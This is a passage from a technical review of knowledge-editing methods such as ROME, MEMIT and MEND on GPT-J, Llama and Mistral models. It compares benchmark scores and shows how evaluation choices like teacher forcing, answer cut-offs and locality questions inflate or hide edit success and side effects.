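| ROME | WikiData_counterfact | 83.2 → 98.6 | 38.7 → 55.9 | 65.4 → 52.0 |
| MEMIT | WikiData_recent | 85.3 → 97.1 | 37.9 → 56.4 | 64.8 → 52.2 |
| MEMIT | zsRE | 83.1 → 95.4 | 51.4 → 52.7 | 25.5 → 48.3 |
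| MEMIT | WikiData_counterfact | 83.4 → 98.1 | 40.1 → 58.6 | 63.7 → 46.6 |
| AdaLoRA | WikiData_recent | 65.6 → 100.0 | 47.2 → 64.7 | 55.8 → 56.4 |
| AdaLoRA | zsRE | 69.9 → 100.0 | 53.0 → 58.0 | 72.2 → 75.8 |
| AdaLoRA | WikiData_counterfact | 72.1 → 100.0 | 55.2 → 69.9 | 66.8 → 70.3 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the new results as better, and edit success and portability did improve. For ROME and MEMIT, however, locality fell by 11 to 17 points on the two WikiData sets, while it roughly doubled on zsRE. Before the revision, ROME seemed to fail on about one in six WikiData_counterfact edits. Afterwards it almost always succeeded but changed nearly half of the answers it should have left alone. A paper that took its ROME baseline from the earlier scores would understate both ROME's success and its side effects on the WikiData sets.

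The discussion in the revised study still states that FT-L, a baseline that fine-tunes a single layer, has better portability than ROME and MEMIT. But in the revised results, FT-L has lower portability than both on all three datasets.

Some EasyEdit scores changed without any explanation in the project's news entries. A separate table in the early-2024 documentation, for zsRE on Llama-2-7B, listed portability as 10.5 for ROME, 6.0 for MEMIT and 0.1 for MEND. The later documentation lists 57.5, 60.6 and 57.0, while reliability, generalization and locality are identical to the last decimal. The edits had evidently not changed, so the developers must have changed how they computed portability or which questions they used. Portability scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable if the papers used EasyEdit versions from different dates.

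MEND's results are hard to interpret for similar reasons. Its edit success on WikiData_recent rose from 76.9 to 95.8 between the two versions of the KnowEdit results, but the correction notice does not mention MEND. Its success on zsRE stayed at 96.7. The developers had also fixed errors in MEND's evaluation in January 2024, which they said had a slight effect.

MEND is often missing from tools and studies that cover Llama-3. EasyEdit's first release for Llama-3-8B did not include it, and Yoon and colleagues left hypernetwork methods to future work. *CounterMoral* (2026) excluded MEND because of a suspected fault in its shared library. A missing or poor MEND score on a newer model may therefore be due more to the software than to the method. Running the same code on GPT-J first is a useful check, since MEND's single-edit scores on zsRE should be close to 98 there.

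## Does a single edit still take hold?

On the original tests, a single ROME or MEMIT edit succeeds almost as often on Llama as on GPT-J. Success rates fall sharply only when the edited model has to generate the whole answer without seeing any of the target answer.

### The original tests on newer models

Gupta and colleagues ran the closest like-for-like comparison, making 1,000 separate CounterFact edits on GPT-J and on Llama-2-7B. They edited layer 5 of each model with the corrected r-ROME and took the other settings from earlier papers. The two "gap" columns show the average difference, in percentage points, between the probabilities of the new and old objects.

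| Method | Model | Efficacy | Gap, edit prompt | Paraphrase | Gap, paraphrases | Neighbourhood | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-J | 100.0 | 99.8 | 97.3 | 73.7 | 81.9 | 92.3 |
| ROME | Llama-2-7B | 100.0 | 99.9 | 96.7 | 68.7 | 80.8 | 91.7 |
| MEMIT | GPT-J | 100.0 | 99.8 | 97.1 | 72.3 | 82.1 | 92.3 |
| MEMIT | Llama-2-7B | 99.6 | 97.4 | 91.7 | 57.8 | 82.8 | 90.9 |

A gap of 99.9 points means that the edited model gives the new object a probability of almost 1. On the edit prompt, this leaves almost no room for a third object to be more likely than both the new and the old one, which is the usual objection to comparing only those two probabilities. The objection does apply to paraphrases. With MEMIT on Llama-2-7B, the new object was more likely than the old one on 91.7 per cent of paraphrases, but the average gap was only 57.8 points.

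Gupta and colleagues also spread the edits over several layers, as MEMIT normally does. ROME's combined score on Llama-2-7B then fell to 90.6, while its GPT-J score did not change. Efficacy on Llama-2-7B was still 99.7, but the gap on the edit prompt shrank to 92.3 points. The paper calls this gap efficacy magnitude and shortens it to EM, which means exact match in most editing papers, so readers could easily mistake 92.3 for the share of answers that the model generated word for word. MEMIT improved on paraphrases when its edits to Llama-2-7B were spread out, with the gap widening from 57.8 to 72.2 points.

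Llama-3-8B scores higher, at about 94 for both methods in the single-edit runs by Yoon and colleagues. But those scores come from the best of the model's 32 layers, and Gupta and colleagues did not search for the best layer in GPT-J, so the difference may be due to the choice of layer.

The drop from GPT-J to Llama-2-7B is larger on zsRE. The table compares Yao and colleagues' GPT-J results with the Llama-2-7B results that Wang and colleagues published with EasyEdit. The two teams share members and used the same dataset.

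| Method | Reliability, GPT-J | Reliability, Llama-2-7B | Generalization, GPT-J | Generalization, Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.2 | 92.5 | 94.9 | 87.0 |
| MEMIT | 99.2 | 92.9 | 87.2 | 86.0 |
| MEND | 98.2 | 94.2 | 97.7 | 90.3 |

Even this drop may be partly an artefact of the code and data versions, which can shift scores by a few points. On the zsRE set in KnowEdit, ROME later scored 96.8 and MEMIT 95.4 on Llama-2-7B with the same toolkit. In EasyEdit's results, the three dedicated methods still clearly outperformed FT-L, a baseline that fine-tunes one layer and reached only 56.9 on reliability and 52.0 on generalization.

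Edits often score close to 100 per cent on the original tests. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports success on the edit prompt at 99.8 per cent for MEMIT on a 13-billion-parameter model and 99.9 per cent for ROME on GPT-NeoX. When nearly every method scores above 90 per cent on nearly every model, the test does little to distinguish good edits from poor ones.

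### QAEdit and a test closer to ordinary use

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether edited models answer correctly in ordinary question answering. It used the version of ROME that corrects the mismatched keys, a problem on which Yang and Sun had led earlier work.

The QAEdit dataset draws on three question-answering benchmarks: Natural Questions (real Google searches), TriviaQA (questions by trivia enthusiasts) and SimpleQA (short factual questions from OpenAI). It has 19,249 records in ten subject categories. GPT-4 identified the subject of each question, which ROME and MEMIT need, and wrote a paraphrase of the question. In one record, the question is who Grete Stern was married to, and the edited model should answer Horacio Coppola.

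The requested answers in QAEdit come from the benchmarks and are meant to be true, unlike those in CounterFact. Yang and colleagues kept only the questions that the unedited model had answered wrongly, between 10,213 and 12,715 per model, so each successful edit corrects an error. For comparison, they ran the same experiments on 10,000 records each from zsRE and CounterFact.

The researchers used EasyEdit to test ROME, MEMIT, MEND and three other methods. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning that computes its loss only on the answer. GRACE keeps edits in a separate codebook and leaves the model's weights unchanged. WISE writes edits to a side memory and routes each query either there or to the original weights. The models were Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. There are no MEND results for Llama-3-8B because the researchers found MEND's code incompatible with that model's architecture.

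Yang and colleagues scored every edit twice, once with the usual test in editing papers and once following standard practice in question answering.

| Part of the test | Usual editing test | Question-answering test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | the question alone | an instruction to answer, then the question |
| Generation | teacher forcing, with the correct earlier tokens supplied | the model continues from its own tokens |
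| Length | cut off at the length of the target | runs to a natural stop, such as a full stop, a new line or an end-of-text marker |
| Scoring | share of tokens that match the target | GPT-4o-mini judges the answer correct or incorrect |

The next table gives reliability after single edits, with the usual test before the arrow and the question-answering test after it.

| Model | Method | zsRE | CounterFact | QAEdit |
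|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | ROME | 96.4 → 74.1 | 99.6 → 83.6 | 95.5 → 58.5 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | MEMIT | 95.0 → 68.5 | 99.7 → 79.7 | 92.9 → 55.2 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | MEND | 96.7 → 28.8 | 99.7 → 47.8 | 94.2 → 33.3 |
| Mistral-7B | ROME | 75.7 → 60.8 | 96.5 → 86.6 | 84.5 → 55.5 |
| Mistral-7B | MEMIT | 86.8 → 70.7 | 96.2 → 88.7 | 85.0 → 56.3 |
| Mistral-7B | MEND | 97.7 → 71.9 | 82.0 → 43.1 | 90.3 → 54.4 |
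| Llama-3-8B | ROME | 99.6 → 82.0 | 99.9 → 87.7 | 98.7 → 69.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | MEMIT | 98.2 → 80.3 | 99.8 → 88.2 | 96.7 → 64.9 |

Every score falls, but ROME and MEMIT still succeed on 55 to 89 per cent of edits, well above the 38.5 per cent on QAEdit that the paper is best known for. The abstract contrasts that figure with about 96 per cent in earlier work. The 38.5 per cent is an average over all six methods on Llama-2-7b-chat, and GRACE (1.2 per cent) and WISE (21.6 per cent) pull it down. Quoting it as the success rate of ROME or MEMIT understates both by at least 16 points.

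MEND's results differ far more between models. On zsRE, its scores for Llama-2-7b-chat and Mistral-7B were within a point of each other in the usual test, but in the question-answering test it scored 28.8 on one and 71.9 on the other.

Generalization falls by similar amounts on zsRE and QAEdit. On QAEdit's paraphrased questions, ROME's score dropped from 74.4 to 41.1 on Llama-2-7b-chat, from 73.5 to 43.5 on Mistral-7B and from 86.5 to 57.0 on Llama-3-8B. MEMIT ended slightly higher than ROME on the first two models, at 45.0 and 48.5, and about the same on Llama-3-8B, at 56.6. An edit that corrects an error carries over to a reworded question about half the time.

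CounterFact's paraphrases were already difficult under the usual test, where ROME scored 45.2 on Llama-2-7b-chat. Gupta and colleagues reported 96.7 for ROME on paraphrases from the same dataset, using Llama-2-7B. The two studies differ in code and perhaps in model version, but most of the gap probably comes from the scoring. Gupta and colleagues required only that the new object be more probable than the old one, whereas the usual test in EasyEdit requires the model's top prediction to match the target. Some methods even scored higher on CounterFact paraphrases in the question-answering test than in the usual one. On Llama-3-8B, for example, ROME scored 49.1 in the question-answering test and 42.2 in the usual one.

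### Teacher forcing, and answers that run on

Teacher forcing keeps learning stable during training, but in an evaluation it gives the model part of the answer. Suppose a tokenizer splits "Horacio Coppola" into Hor, acio, Cop and pola, and the edited model would write "Horacio Quiroga" without teacher forcing. With it, the model gets the first two tokens right and the third wrong. The evaluator then supplies the correct third token, Cop, which makes pola easy to guess. Three of the four tokens match, so the edit scores 75 per cent even though the model's own answer would have been wrong.

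Teacher forcing raises scores more for longer answers. If a model predicts each token correctly with probability p whenever the earlier ones are correct, its average score under teacher forcing is p, and its probability of writing all n tokens correctly on its own is pⁿ. The two are equal for a one-token answer, but with p = 0.95 and four tokens they are 95 and 81 per cent.

Yang and colleagues used 3,000 QAEdit records to measure the effect of each difference on Llama-3-8B. Their runs are arranged below so that each row changes one more part of the usual test.

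| Test | ROME | MEMIT | FT-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 98.5 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
| Add an instruction to the prompt | 93.0 | 90.7 | 93.7 |
| Remove teacher forcing | 85.1 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| Let GPT-4o-mini judge the answer | 78.3 | 70.4 | 75.1 |
| Let the answer run to a natural stop | 55.6 | 52.9 | 52.8 |

Removing the cut-off lowers scores the most. ROME loses 22.7 points from this change, compared with 7.9 from removing teacher forcing, 6.8 from the judge and 5.5 from the instruction. MEMIT loses 17.5 points without the cut-off and 12.1 without teacher forcing. Letting the model continue from its own tokens explains less than a fifth of ROME's total loss. The abstract singles out teacher forcing as a key problem, which is partly fair because teacher forcing also fixes the length of the answer.

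The size of each effect also depends on the other settings. With the bare question as the prompt, Yang and colleagues removed teacher forcing and added the judge, and ROME still scored 95.4 when they cut the answer to the target's length. When they let the answer run on, the score halved to 47.8. So on the exact question used for the edit, the edited model nearly always began with the right answer but often made it wrong by continuing. The instruction lowers scores when the evaluator trims the answer but raises them when the model has to stop by itself, from 47.8 to 55.6 for ROME.

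In one of the paper's examples, the question is "When does April Fools' Day end at noon?" and the target is "April 1st". The edited model writes "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". The usual test keeps only as many tokens as the target has, which leaves "April 1st", so the edit scores as fully correct. In the question-answering test, the judge reads the whole sentence, which contradicts itself, and the edit counts as a failure. In another example, the model correctly names Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics, then keeps repeating his name.

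These failures differ from not learning the fact. The Nobel Prize answer still starts with the right name, so a program that kept only the first few words might be unaffected. The April answer is worse because a reader could not tell which date to believe. Part of the cause is probably how the methods define an edit. ROME and MEMIT search for a value that makes the new object probable, and FT-M trains on the answer tokens, so if the target has no end marker, none of them teaches the model to stop after it. Yang and colleagues name reliable stopping as a goal for future methods.

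The same explanation does not fit GRACE, although the paper applies it to both GRACE and WISE. GRACE's edits stopped working because the instruction in the prompt changed the wording around the question. With that instruction, GRACE scored 0.3 per cent on Llama-3-8B even when the evaluator trimmed its answers to the target's length.

The controlled runs also differ from the paper's main results. After all four changes, ROME scored 55.6 on Llama-3-8B, compared with 69.1 in the main table for the same model, dataset and type of test. MEMIT scored 52.9 in the controlled runs and 64.9 in the main table. A random sample of 3,000 records should score within about two points of the full set, so chance can't explain the difference, and the paper doesn't explain it. The ranking of the four effects is probably more reliable than their exact sizes.

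### Are newer models harder to edit, or was the old test too easy?

Most of the evidence suggests that the difference in scores comes from the test rather than from newer models being harder to edit. Yang and colleagues scored ROME's zsRE edits on Llama-3-8B at 99.6 in one test and 82.0 in the other, and the model can't account for that difference because it was the same in both. Llama-3-8B was also the newest of the three models, and ROME did better on it than on the other two in both tests and on all three datasets. This is the opposite of what we would expect if newer models were generally harder to edit.

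Mistral-7B is a partial exception, since ROME reached only 75.7 per cent on zsRE even under the usual test. But MEND reached 97.7 per cent on the same questions and ROME reached 96.5 per cent on CounterFact, so Mistral-7B is not hard to edit in general. ROME settings that don't suit the model could produce this pattern, and Yang and colleagues do not report tuning them.

A proper answer requires GPT-J in the same test, which Yang and colleagues did not include. Other researchers have scored text generated by edited GPT-J, but with different questions and scoring. In *MQuAKE* (2023), GPT-J wrote out its reasoning for questions that require several facts. It answered 19.9 per cent correctly after ROME edits, 11.8 per cent after MEMIT and 11.7 per cent after MEND. Those questions test portability more than recall of the edited fact. *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024) scored longer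 passages for consistency with the edit. ROME raised GPT-J's score from −22.6 to 11.3, while MEMIT raised it only to 0.8, although the two methods score almost the same on the probability comparison.

Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025) provide the nearest substitute in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*. They edited GPT-J with MEMIT in batches of 16. It scored 72.7 on zsRE by token matching and 62.9 when they searched 20 generated tokens for the target. So GPT-J also loses about ten points when it has to write the answer, even though the search ignores anything after a correct answer. The drop would probably be larger if a judge scored untrimmed answers, but none of these studies tried that on GPT-J after single edits. The very high GPT-J scores in the original papers are therefore not evidence that GPT-J would do better than Llama-3-8B in ordinary question answering.

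### Rankings change with the scoring

Methods lose different numbers of points under a stricter test, so papers can't rely on the usual test to compare them. On zsRE with Llama-2-7b-chat, ROME ranked fifth of six on the usual test, behind FT-M (100.0), WISE (99.9), GRACE (98.6) and MEND (96.7). In Yang and colleagues' stricter question-answering test, ROME came first with 74.1, followed by MEMIT with 68.5, while WISE scored 13.9 and GRACE 3.3.

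Pohl and colleagues found smaller reversals on GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. They compared MEMIT with LoRA, which fine-tunes small added matrices, and with two methods that leave the weights unchanged and put the new facts in the prompt. One includes all 16 facts in the batch, and the other retrieves the four closest to the question. They took 2,048 examples from each dataset and applied every scoring method the data allowed. The table gives their CounterFact results for GPT-J.

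| Method | New object more probable than old | Target tokens predicted, token by token | Target found in generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 86.6 | 31.2 | 46.2 |
| Four retrieved facts in the prompt | 80.0 | 36.5 | 50.5 |
| All facts in the prompt | 79.4 | 39.1 | 51.1 |
| LoRA | 68.8 | 35.6 | 44.2 |
| No edit | 61.4 | 9.5 | 20.0 |

MEMIT ranks first of the four methods under the probability comparison, which its inventors used to score CounterFact, and last under token matching. Pohl and colleagues write that it also ranked last on generated text, but in their table LoRA scores lower on both models. All these scores evidently combine edit success with results on neighbourhood questions, which the model should answer as before. The unedited model gets 61.4 per cent under the probability comparison, which would be impossible if only edit prompts counted.

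The scoring method can also change how large an improvement looks. On MQuAKE's questions, GPT-J edited with MEMIT scored barely higher than unedited GPT-J under token matching (21.1 against 20.4), but about three times as high when the generated text was scored (15.3 against 5.0).

Searching generated text for the target can also produce false matches. For the prompt "Alcide De Gasperi worked in", the target was "Rome". GPT-J wrote several sentences about his career in the Italian parliament and then gave Rome as his birthplace, which counted as a success. Pohl and colleagues checked 200 such answers by hand, most of which had the target late in the text. False matches became more common once the answer ran past about 30 tokens.

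With 24-token answers, the text search agreed with the human raters in 88 to 92 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, used as a judge, agreed with them in 90 to 96 per cent of cases, but Mistral-7B-Instruct did so in only 63 to 76 per cent. The reliability of a language-model judge therefore depends on which model is used. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and say that, in their own check, it was closer to human judgement than exact matching was.

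### Writing the new answer but choosing the old one

Even when an edited model writes the new answer freely, it may not give that answer to another form of the same question. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares what edited models write with what they choose in a multiple-choice question. The options include the new answer and the model's answer before editing, and one version adds "uncertain". In the main example, the edited model writes that Superman belongs to the DC Universe but chooses its old answer, "New Gods", in the multiple-choice question. Gu and colleagues call this surface compliance.

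Gu and colleagues made about 1,000 zsRE edits in sequence on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with three newer methods: AlphaEdit, a locate-then-edit method, and RLEdit and UltraEdit, which they class with MEND. Their experiments do not include ROME, MEMIT or single edits. The first two columns below give exact-match scores, and the last shows how often the model chose the new answer.

| Model | Written answer, teacher forcing | Written answer, no teacher forcing | New answer chosen |
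|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 45.7 | 18.1 | 33.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2 | 78.0 | 79.4 |
| RLEdit | 93.6 | 72.5 | 41.9 |
| UltraEdit | 89.9 | 58.5 | 37.3 |

Teacher forcing adds 18 to 31 points for the edited models and 28 for the unedited one, so it inflates the baseline as well as the edited models' scores. Models edited with RLEdit and UltraEdit show the mismatch that Gu and colleagues describe. They wrote the new answer in more than half of cases but chose it only slightly more often than the unedited model did. According to the paper's text, both fell below the unedited model and chose "uncertain" much more often. The table does not show this, perhaps because its figures come from the version without the "uncertain" option.

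Models edited with AlphaEdit, the method most closely related to ROME and MEMIT, chose the new answer about as often as they wrote it. These averages give little sign of surface compliance in the locate-then-edit family, although a model could still choose the new answer on some questions and write it on others.

RLEdit's result also shows that comparing the probabilities of the new and old answers can overstate how well an edit works. When the model answered freely after RLEdit edits, Gu and colleagues found that the new answer's log-probability exceeded the old one's by 8.17 on average, which typically makes the new answer about 3,500 times as probable. The model still gave the new answer only 41.9 per cent of the time. A CounterFact-style test would count most of these edits as successes, because it checks only whether the new answer is more probable than the old one.

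Gu and colleagues conclude that these methods imitate the target without changing what the model has stored. The results support the narrower claim that the edits work in one format and often fail in another. A multiple-choice question shows the model the old answer, which may make the model more likely to choose it, whatever the weights contain. A thousand edits in a row could also have damaged the model's general ability to handle multiple-choice questions. Gu and colleagues checked for effects of wording and option order, but they did not repeat the test after single edits.

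Text in the prompt can override even an edit that passes both tests. When Gu and colleagues put a passage supporting the old answer before the question, the share of new answers after editing with AlphaEdit fell from 79.4 to about 6 per cent. The unedited model's share also fell, from 33.7 to 14.0 per cent, but it started much lower.

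## What else does a single edit disturb?

A single ROME or MEMIT edit on a 7B or 8B model leaves most facts about other subjects unchanged. However, it often changes the model's other answers about the edited subject, and the model seldom updates the facts that follow from the new one. The usual locality tests miss the changed answers about the edited subject because they use questions about other subjects.

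### Why a locality score of 99 per cent can hide damage

ROME's formula predicts where the side effects will be. If an edit has the key k, any other input k′ to the edited matrix receives the fraction

(kᵀC⁻¹k′) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

of the edit's shift. An unrelated subject usually has a very different key, so its fraction is close to zero. For another question about the same subject, the fraction is close to 1, because the key comes from the last token of the subject's name. These models read from left to right, so nothing after the name can affect the key. "Jean Smart works as" and "Jean Smart was born in" have exactly the same key, and the edited matrix returns the same altered value for both.

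Only the later layers can then distinguish the two questions. ROME's penalty on changes to "{subject} is a" gives some protection, but it covers only one prompt. In *Precise Localization of Memories*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) edited Llama-2-7B to change the occupation of the actress Jean Smart from voice actor to cello teacher, then asked the model where she was born. It answered Hradec Kralove in the Czech Republic after the ROME edit and Sárvár in Hungary after the MEMIT edit, although she was born in Seattle. The relation came before the name in these prompts, so the keys could differ, but evidently not by enough to prevent these errors.

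The locality questions in zsRE and CounterFact are all about subjects other than the edited one. If an edit to a fact about Jean Smart spoiled half of what a model knows about her and 1 per cent of its answers about everyone else, it would still score 99 per cent on such questions.

KnowEdit, the benchmark behind EasyEdit's corrected results, has the opposite bias. Pan and colleagues found that at most 0.9 per cent of the locality prompts change the subject in each of the three KnowEdit datasets they used. This probably explains most of the gap between ROME's locality of about 50 on Llama-2-7B in EasyEdit's results and the neighbourhood score of 80.8 that Gupta and colleagues measured on the same model.

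### HalluEditBench: correcting mistakes the model really makes

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, built a benchmark called HalluEditBench because the older datasets don't check that the model was wrong before the edit. On Llama2-7B, they measured accuracy before and after single edits on three of those datasets. (WikiBio contains biographical text.)

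| | WikiData_recent | zsRE | WikiBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 47.4 | 37.5 | 61.4 |
| After ROME | 97.4 | 96.9 | 95.9 |
| After MEMIT | 97.1 | 95.9 | 94.7 |
| After FT-M | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

An edit corrects nothing if the model could already answer the question, even when the edit is scored as a success. But the scoring probably inflates the first row, because Huang and colleagues followed KnowEdit's evaluation setting and teacher forcing also raises the scores of unedited models. The zsRE results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct showed this.

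To find real errors, Huang and colleagues took 143,557 facts from Wikidata, covering 26 topics in nine domains. They removed subject-relation pairs with more than one correct object, because a model could give a correct answer other than the recorded one. They used rules to turn the remaining facts into questions and kept those that each model answered wrongly. That left 12,619 errors for Llama2-7B, 13,210 for Llama3-8B and 14,366 for Mistral-v0.3-7B, all in their chat or instruction-tuned versions. They sampled about 2,000 errors per model for the editing experiments. Every method starts from an efficacy of zero because the model answered all of these questions wrongly before editing.

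GPT-4o wrote the test questions, which the researchers then inspected by hand. One edit corrects Llama3-8B's answer for the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago from "Pierrepont Hill" to El Cerro del Aripo.

| Dimension | Example of a test | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | What is the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago? | correct answer |
| Generalization | a rewording, two yes-or-no questions, a multiple-choice question and a reversed question | correct answer |
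| Portability | In which mountain range is that point? (and chains of up to six steps) | correct answer |
| Locality | What is the capital of Trinidad and Tobago? | same answer as before |
| Robustness | the user says the answer was wrong and asks whether it is El Cerro del Aripo, up to ten times | "Yes" |

Huang and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT, FT-L, FT-M, LoRA, GRACE and in-context editing (ICE), which puts the new fact in the prompt. They did not test MEND. The efficacy ranking, from worst to best, was generally FT-L, FT-M, MEMIT, ROME, LoRA, ICE and GRACE. FT-M, which was almost perfect on the older datasets, corrected only about 60 per cent of the errors on Llama2-7B and Mistral-v0.3-7B, and MEMIT dropped by a similar amount. GRACE ranked first despite failing almost completely on QAEdit, but the efficacy test here repeats the original question without an added instruction.

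Every method except ICE either raised generalization slightly or lowered it, and GRACE lowered it on all five question types. Scores were above zero before editing because a model that gets the direct question wrong may still choose the right option from a list. The score is broader than the usual paraphrase test because it includes reversed questions, which ROME was never designed to handle.

Most methods scored below the unedited model on portability questions with chains of two to six steps. The unedited models answered some of these questions correctly even though they got the first fact in the chain wrong. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised the final answers. If so, an edit can correct the first fact but disturb a correct memorised answer.

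Locality was poor as well. On Llama3-8B and Mistral-v0.3-7B, every method except FT-M and ICE scored below 40 per cent, so ROME and MEMIT changed more than 60 per cent of the answers that should have stayed the same. FT-M reached about 80 per cent on Mistral-v0.3-7B, and ICE reached about 60 per cent on Llama3-8B. The ranking of the methods depended on the model.

| Locality rank | Llama2-7B | Mistral-v0.3-7B |
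|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | FT-M | FT-M |
| 2 | LoRA | ICE |
| 3 | ICE | GRACE |
| 4 | FT-L | ROME |
| 5 | ROME | MEMIT |
| 6 | MEMIT | LoRA |
| 7 (worst) | GRACE | FT-L |

LoRA fell from second place to sixth. FT-L scored around 60 per cent on business questions with Llama2-7B but almost zero with Mistral-v0.3-7B. A method's ranking on one 7B model is therefore a weak guide to its ranking on another.

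ROME and MEMIT did best on robustness. On Llama3-8B and Mistral-v0.3-7B, their scores stayed high and almost flat as the user kept objecting, while ICE and GRACE did poorly. On Llama2-7B, all the methods' scores dropped sharply. The question names the correct answer, so a model that tends to agree with whatever it is asked would also score well. That makes the robustness results less convincing than the locality ones.

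### Reconciling HalluEditBench with the QAEdit study

Yang and colleagues' QAEdit study found much milder side effects from single edits than Huang and colleagues found with HalluEditBench, although both tested ROME and MEMIT on Llama and Mistral models of 7B or 8B. Much of the difference comes from the choice of locality questions. The zsRE and CounterFact questions are about subjects other than the edited one, while the HalluEditBench questions cover other well-known facts about the edited subject, where ROME's formula applies almost the full shift. For example, an edit about Trinidad and Tobago's highest point can leave the answer to a question about an Australian strike unchanged but still change the answer about Trinidad and Tobago's capital. Both sets of scores can be right, but the HalluEditBench scores are the relevant ones for someone who wants to correct one fact about a person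 or company.

HalluEditBench may still overstate the damage because it counts any changed answer, including a change from one wrong answer to another. ICE doesn't change the weights, yet it changed about 40 per cent of Llama3-8B's answers, so some answers evidently change easily. But ROME gets similar figures on a benchmark that scores whether answers are correct instead of whether they stayed the same.

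### RippleEdits: facts that should change together

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces the RippleEdits benchmark and defines the ripple effect of an edit as all the other facts that the model must add, change or delete to stay consistent with it. Suppose a model gives Beth as Anna's mother, and an edit changes the mother to Dora, whose children are Erik and Fay. The edited model should now name Erik and Fay as Anna's siblings. It should also give Dora's birthplace as the birthplace of Anna's mother. Its answer for Anna's date of birth should stay the same.

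RippleEdits uses six criteria:

- Logical generalization: a fact that follows by a rule, such as the new siblings.
- Compositionality I: a fact about the new object, such as where Anna's mother was born.
- Compositionality II: a question that reaches the edited subject through someone else, such as who the mother of Carl's wife is, if Carl is married to Anna.
- Subject aliasing: the same question with another name for the subject.
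- Preservation: when a relation can have several objects, the old ones remain after the edit adds a new one.
- Relation specificity: other facts about the subject, such as Anna's date of birth, stay correct.

The edits include 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 false facts about randomly chosen subjects and 1,000 false facts about popular ones. Cohen and colleagues scored only successful edits, and only test questions whose underlying facts the model knew before the edit. A low score therefore can't be due to a failed edit, and is unlikely to be due to missing knowledge of the other facts. The model writes up to 20 tokens, and an answer counts as correct if the target or one of its aliases appears anywhere in them.

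Cohen and colleagues adapted ROME to the original LLaMA-7B but did not run MEMIT or MEND on it. The table compares ROME's scores on LLaMA-7B with its scores on GPT-J.

| ROME's score | GPT-J | LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random subjects, average of all six criteria | 48.8 | 48.7 |
| Random subjects, logical generalization | 53.8 | 54.3 |
| Random subjects, relation specificity | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| Popular subjects, logical generalization | 5.5 | 22.0 |
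| Recent facts, compositionality I | 29.5 | 47.8 |

The relation-specificity scores are the most worrying. The model knew the tested facts before the edit, so a score of 38.9 means ROME made LLaMA-7B lose about 61 per cent of them. Rewording can't explain the loss, because the test accepted the right answer anywhere in the text. It therefore seems less likely that HalluEditBench's scoring explains its locality of under 40 per cent on Llama3-8B and Mistral.

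LLaMA-7B matches GPT-J on random subjects and does better in the last two rows. But the filter left each model with a different set of questions. On random subjects, it kept about 49 per cent of the test questions for LLaMA-7B and 34 per cent for GPT-J, so LLaMA-7B's gains may partly reflect which questions remained. Both models did much worse on logical generalization for popular subjects than for random ones, perhaps because more connected facts would need to change.

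Cohen and colleagues also read 200 wrong answers that LLaMA-7B gave after ROME edits. The model still gave the old answer in 20.5 per cent of them and declined to answer in 45 per cent, with text such as "unknown" or "a mystery". The remaining 34.5 per cent were wrong objects or unrelated text. So when ROME fails to update a related fact, it usually damages that fact rather than leaving it unchanged. GPT-2 XL gave the old answer a little more often (27 per cent) and produced more wrong or unrelated text (42 per cent).

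MEND fails in a different way, at least on GPT-2 XL. Averaged over the three sets of edits, it scored 39.1 on logical generalization, compared with 26.5 for ROME and 29.0 for MEMIT. But on the two compositionality tests it scored 17.0 and 13.6, while ROME and MEMIT scored between 35 and 40.

### Has portability improved on newer models?

Pan and colleagues offer a better comparison because they ran ROME and MEMIT on GPT-J, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B with the same questions and also scored each model before editing. The results below are for KnowEdit's false facts about popular subjects. "Reasoning" questions require a further step from the edited fact, and the last column shows locality on other facts about the same subject.

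| Model | Edit | Alias | Logical | Reasoning | Same-subject locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | none | 21.7 | 14.8 | 18.6 | – |
| GPT-J | ROME | 74.1 | 16.1 | 29.2 | 37.4 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 56.5 | 16.7 | 25.9 | 53.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | none | 27.8 | 26.1 | 26.2 | – |
| Llama-2-7B | ROME | 72.2 | 25.8 | 35.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | MEMIT | 76.2 | 25.2 | 35.0 | 45.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | none | 23.1 | 21.7 | 22.8 | – |
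| Llama-3-8B | ROME | 74.6 | 21.2 | 34.5 | 41.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | MEMIT | 72.6 | 20.7 | 31.9 | 39.5 |

The Llama models score higher than GPT-J on logical and reasoning questions both before and after an edit. ROME raises reasoning scores by 10.6 points for GPT-J, 8.9 for Llama-2-7B and 11.7 for Llama-3-8B, and the differences between these gains are within the margins of error. On logical questions, which test facts that follow from the edit by a rule, neither method changes any of the three models' scores by more than two points. An edit therefore propagates no better on Llama-3-8B than on GPT-J.

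Aliases are the exception, but only for MEMIT, whose alias score rises from 56.5 on GPT-J to over 70 on both Llama models. MEMIT's same-subject locality falls from 53.2 to 39.5 on Llama-3-8B. Its Llama settings may produce a stronger edit, which would apply to more names for the subject but also alter more of the subject's other facts.

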